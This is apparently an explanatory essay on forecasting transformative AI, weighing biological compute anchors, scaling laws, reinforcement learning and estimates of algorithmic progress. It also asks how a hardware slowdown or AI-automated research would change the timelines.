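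Evidence from chess is mixed on whether hardware or software matters more. Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with modern ones. Modern algorithms would have let a team win that championship with about 50 times less computing power, while modern hardware would have made the computation much more than 1,000 times cheaper. But the old algorithms could not play at the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of hardware, so software mattered far more at that level.

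Kosoy pointed out that, on Xu's account, biology sets an upper limit on the computation AI would need. If researchers quickly find a nearly optimal method for whatever hardware they have, AI should match the brain by the time it has as much computation as evolution used to develop the brain. It could happen much sooner if evolution was wasteful, which Cotra also thought likely. Using the anchors to set an upper limit is more defensible than picking a date from the middle of them, but a limit of 10^41 FLOP rules out very little.

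Yudkowsky expected Cotra's date to be too late, because a new approach might learn more like a child and less like evolution. But a new approach could also need more computation, as deep learning did compared with the programs Moravec had in mind, and Moravec's early dates had been too soon. Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's Law", the joke that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast did not keep that distance, since her 2020 date of 2052 was 32 years away and her revised 2022 date of 2040 was only 18 years away.

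Events so far support Yudkowsky on the direction of the error and Cotra on how AI would advance. Most of the error came from measurable improvements in methods that the model could have included, and with better inputs it would have given a date in the early 2030s. The anchors remain untested, because nobody will know how much computation AGI takes until someone has built it.

### The anchors and the training runs of 2026

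The largest training runs have already used more computation than the smallest anchor, which is what a brain computes in 32 years. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that amount, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies rarely publish such figures now, but if training compute has kept growing fourfold a year since Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is plausible because Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

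Cotra's figures are for the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to include better algorithms. If efficiency has tripled each year, a run in 2026 is worth

4 × 10^27 × 3^6 ≈ 3 × 10^30 FLOP

in 2020 terms. This is well above Cotra's median for the human-lifetime hypothesis and about a third of her median for short-horizon networks. By her probabilities, it covers most of the first hypothesis' 5% and nearly half of the second's 20%, which makes the chance that companies can already afford enough computation a little over 10%. Her forecast reached that level in 2031, so AI is about five years ahead of it.

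Recent models also give some reason to put more weight on the hypotheses that require less computation. Cotra thought AI might have to learn long tasks by practising them from beginning to end, which is why long horizons require so much computation. Yet companies still train language models largely by having them predict the next token, and the best public models now have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours. These models also learn from longer exercises, so this does not prove that short horizons are enough. Models are still weakest at work that is hard to check, and Cotra expected the slow, unclear feedback on such work to make training require more computation.

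If a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030, as Epoch AI concluded, and algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, that run would be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This exceeds Cotra's medians for the three hypotheses that require the least computation, but is about a tenth of the median of her overall distribution. So even on her original probabilities, the chance that enough computation for transformative AI will be affordable by 2030 would be somewhat less than even.

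After that, the timing depends largely on how far growth slows. Spending and run lengths might level off in 2030 while computation continues to get 49% cheaper each year. If efficiency also keeps tripling, effective compute would then reach the long-horizon figure of 10^38 around 2036. If chips stopped getting cheaper as well, as Holloway expects, it would get there around 2038. A complete halt in hardware progress would therefore delay AI by only about two years, if researchers could keep finding better methods just as fast without more computing power for their experiments.

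## What software would it need, and can better software make up for slower hardware?

Fast computers need the right software to become intelligent. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that writing it would take far longer than building the hardware. They were replying to Kurzweil's forecast that AI would bring about a "Singularity" by 2045.

### The complexity brake

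According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, because science had barely begun and would have to speed up enormously.

Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down instead. In a passage Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They considered the brain an extreme case, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, while a computer has billions of identical transistors.

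Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen cited only an old essay and ignored the arguments in his book. His main reply was that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. That is far too little to specify every circuit separately, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, went further and argued that nobody needs to understand the brain, because scanners let people model systems they do not understand.

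Allen and Greaves were right that hardware would not be enough, because by Carlsmith's central estimate chips have been fast enough since 2022. But they were wrong to think that advanced software first needed a scientific theory of human thought. A trained network helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody could have written down the steps by which a person might prove it, and researchers still cannot fully explain how such networks work. Kurzweil and Cannon were right that no such theory was needed, although copying the brain contributed little. Kurzweil's point about compact designs has also held up well, since the code that defines a language model is short and nearly all of the model's complexity comes from its training data.

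The complexity brake may still slow AI research. Economists find that in fields from farming to semiconductors, new ideas get harder to discover, so steady progress takes more and more research effort. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of theoretical physics, which advanced quickly after the discovery of quantum mechanics and later slowed. AI research could avoid this slowdown only if AI adds to the research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

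### What has driven progress since then

Much of the progress up to 2023 came from making models larger and training them on more text. Developers could plan this because a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls in a regular way. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described it with the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For their own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

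L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text needs 100 times the computation, and its loss is

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814.

The part of the loss that training can remove has fallen by about half, from 0.246 to 0.124. Formulas that predict a model's loss are called scaling laws. They don't predict which abilities the model will gain, so we can't use them to work out what loss would amount to AGI.

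From 2024, developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the model solves a problem in five of 100 attempts, it can learn from those five, but it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. The method is also hard to use when no program can check the answer.

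The gains were large. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its progress came entirely from later stages of training. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% that year, largely without bigger training runs.

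This training also taught models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times more computation in the first stage of training. But reasoning models need more computation to produce each answer.

Agent tools added another kind of improvement. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes "agent harnesses", such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which break a large project into tasks that a model can handle. They also let the model run programs, read the results and try again.

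Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. In February 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The slowdown had not begun by November, when METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still meant tenfold growth a year.

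### Does AI need new ideas?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people in 2025, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the October 2026 poll, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so we can't conclude from them that opinion has shifted, but doubts about present methods are still common.

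One reason for doubt is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 5,000 lifetimes to read, 50 times as long as GPT-3's training data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples, and thinks companies have mostly given them broader and better data.

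Models also lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience on the job. A new employee knows the firm much better after six months, but a model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. This training would be pointless if models could learn nearly the way people do, because they would pick up such skills at work.

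Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that a language model learns to imitate what people write, but has no goal in the world and cannot learn from the consequences of its actions. Training on checkable tasks partly addresses his objection, because it rewards models for results. However, this learning normally stops before customers get the model.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs a world model, an internal sense of how the physical world behaves that lets it predict what its actions will do. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes:

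16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 ≈ 10^14 bytes.

That is about as much data as the largest language models read, and little of it is in books. The comparison weakens the argument from sample efficiency, because it suggests that children need a lot of data too. But blind children also grow up intelligent, so the amount of visual data can hardly be what matters.

People who think current methods will be enough can point to the mathematics results of 2026. Proving a theorem that no one had managed to prove for more than a century takes ideas that are not in the training data. A machine also may not need to learn exactly as people do. An agent can keep notes and read them before each job, and developers can retrain their models every few months.

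If new ideas are necessary after all, AI might help to find them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a scenario in which AI first automates AI research, where programs can check much of the work and experts are close at hand. AI would then invent a learning method as efficient as a person's and use it to master other jobs from little real data. The article expects the need for data to slow this down considerably. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

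The main question is whether AI's skill at work that can be checked carries over to other work. The evidence is mixed, because AI now proves famous theorems but remains weaker at work that is hard to check.

Some of the people in this dispute changed their expectations in 2026. According to Zvi, Patel moved his predicted dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Paul Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause in development. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models, so he had not changed his mind by then. Marcus has moved less. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he called Claude Code a real advance but credited much of the recent progress to code interpreters, checking programs and harnesses. He has long argued that neural networks need such symbolic tools, and he still considers unreliability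 the main problem.

The optimists have shifted as well, since OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came from reinforcement learning rather than ever larger base models. Both sides can therefore claim to have been right, depending on whether reinforcement learning and agent tools count as new ideas. If they do, AI did need new ideas, and developers found some within a few years. If not, existing methods have gone much further than most of the AAAI respondents probably expected.

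### How fast is software improving?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of how fast training methods improve. It found that the computation needed for a given performance had fallen to a third each year, a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Its main model assumed that an improvement reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale, because the data suggested that exceptions hardly mattered.

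Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a small language model one at a time. Most had raised its efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but together the improvements made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and models that use only some of their weights at a time brings the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

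Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at several sizes. The transformer needed an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. If the trend holds up to the leading models of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between weights and data, which Hoffmann's scaling law made possible, reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes by a factor of 2.6. Together, these make a gain of about 3,400-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and the better balance, the two changes that depend on scale.

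Measured software progress can therefore continue without new ideas. Suppose a design is 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^16 FLOP, and its advantage doubles whenever computation grows tenfold. At 10^22 FLOP it is 8 × 2^6 = 512 times as efficient. A company that keeps enlarging its training runs will see its advantage over the old design grow every year, while one that stays at 10^16 FLOP will see no further progress after the switch.

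The factor of 352 is uncertain because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate assumes that their trend holds for another five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) combined a published model design and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Beren had already argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress.

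The annual rate depends heavily on what researchers measure.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, as leading models grew | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, at a constant 10^16 FLOP | About 1.35 times |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Designs and data at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
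| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | About 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10 times (80% range 2 to 50) |

The fifth row comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold in seven years. The last row is a personal best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The article acknowledges that tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, even though their designs are fairly similar. Better data could account for some of this, and so could distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, because estimates usually leave out the computation used for the larger model.

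Agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that imply that the required computation halves every six to eight months, and finds that they describe different things. One concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

### What would a hardware slowdown cost?

If physical computation grows by a factor h each year and software efficiency by a factor s, effective compute grows by h × s. The time until it has grown by a factor G is

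years = ln G / (ln h + ln s),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take G as 10,000, Davidson's best guess for the distance from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, this takes

9.21 / (1.61 + 1.10) = 3.4 years.

Now let hardware growth run at half speed, so that computation doubles every 10.4 months instead of every 5.2. The yearly factor falls from 5 to √5, or 2.24, and the wait becomes

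9.21 / (0.80 + 1.10) = 4.8 years.

Halving the growth of hardware therefore causes a delay of about 17 months. If software improves tenfold a year, the delay is only seven months. In both cases software makes up for much of the slowdown, because it keeps improving at the same rate.

That assumption is doubtful. Researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which use most of a developer's computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computation in 2024 on final training runs. Small experiments are not always a good substitute for large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If the value of a method grows with scale, slower hardware growth also reduces the benefit of methods researchers have already found.

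The table shows how much this matters, on the assumption that some share of software progress, measured in doublings, slows in proportion to hardware growth while the rest continues as before.

| Share of software progress that depends on hardware growth | Present growth | Half speed | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 years | 4.8 years | 8.4 years |
| Half | 3.4 years | 5.7 years | 17 years |
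| 88% | 3.4 years | 6.5 years | 70 years |

The bottom row uses the share that Gundlach and colleagues calculated and is probably too pessimistic. Their figure covers the years up to 2023 and leaves out most improvements in data and all of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved a good deal in a year when training compute hardly grew, which is hard to explain if nearly all progress depends on scale. Still, with no growth at all, the wait in this example could be anywhere from 8 to 70 years, so a complete halt in hardware progress might add much more than a couple of years.

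### Can AI researchers overcome a shortage of computing power?

AI could make up for slower hardware by doing more of the research. How much this helps depends on whether extra researchers can replace experiments. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of (researchers × experiments). If AI multiplies the number of researchers by 100 and the number of experiments stays the same, progress becomes ten times as fast. But if every idea needs its own experiment and the computers are already busy, the extra researchers don't speed up progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure which case is closer to the truth was inconclusive.

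The AI Futures Model, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and others use for their forecasts, falls between these extremes. In this model, programming labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, determines how much it learns from each one. A compute slowdown reduces both experiments and training. But if AI's research taste doubles what the company learns from each experiment, the company can make the same progress with half as many.

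In August 2026 the group began to anchor the model to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the multiple minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace them when it made them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His actual forecast was half a year earlier, partly because the full model includes AI speeding up its own development. The August version also made very sudden progress less likely, because it accounted for the need to train a new AI model before a company benefits from a better method.

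METR's report then showed AI speeding up progress much sooner than the model had predicted. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got February 2027 for AI that can replace the best researchers. The date moved later again when they also required that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May. They stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration in overall progress is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since progress depends on more than labour. They could not reach firm conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

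Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating if people stopped adding researchers and computing power from outside. In their model, this happens if

return to research × gain in research per point × points from better software > 1.

The "points" are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. A given proportional gain in efficiency adds 6.5 times as many points, so a gain of 1% adds 0.065. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1 / 6.5, or 15%. From engineers' own reports, they put the actual figure at about 9%, which gives

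1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59.

A 1% improvement in software thus leads to a further 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, adding up to about 2.4% in the long run. The boost is substantial, but it fades out. If a 1% improvement led to more than a further 1%, each round would be larger than the last.

The answer depends on how fast software is improving, which is disputed. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the result to 1.2, which is above the threshold. If half of the measured threefold progress came from larger training runs, the return falls to 0.5 and the result to 0.29. The estimate dates from September, before METR's report. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising.

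Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be short or narrow. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each take half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. AI might also get much better at writing fast code and doing other work that can be checked, without improving at the broader skills that most jobs require.

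Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Epoch AI's author also expects computing power to be a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient within a year of AI taking over AI research. News India Times also argues that computing power is a bottleneck, using the Manhattan Project as a comparison. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took only 4% of the project's budget, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

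In evidence from Anthropic, however, METR's researchers found no convincing signs of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). They also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Zvi points out that Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the public report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Mother Jones reports that Cotra thinks the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

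Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026) reports another objection, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute does not answer it, because a company can also use extra computing power to run experiments and AI systems that do research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's progress may therefore show what AI systems can do as researchers when they have plenty of computing power, which is weak evidence about what they could do if hardware stopped improving.

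Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more. AI companies could ask their research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both.
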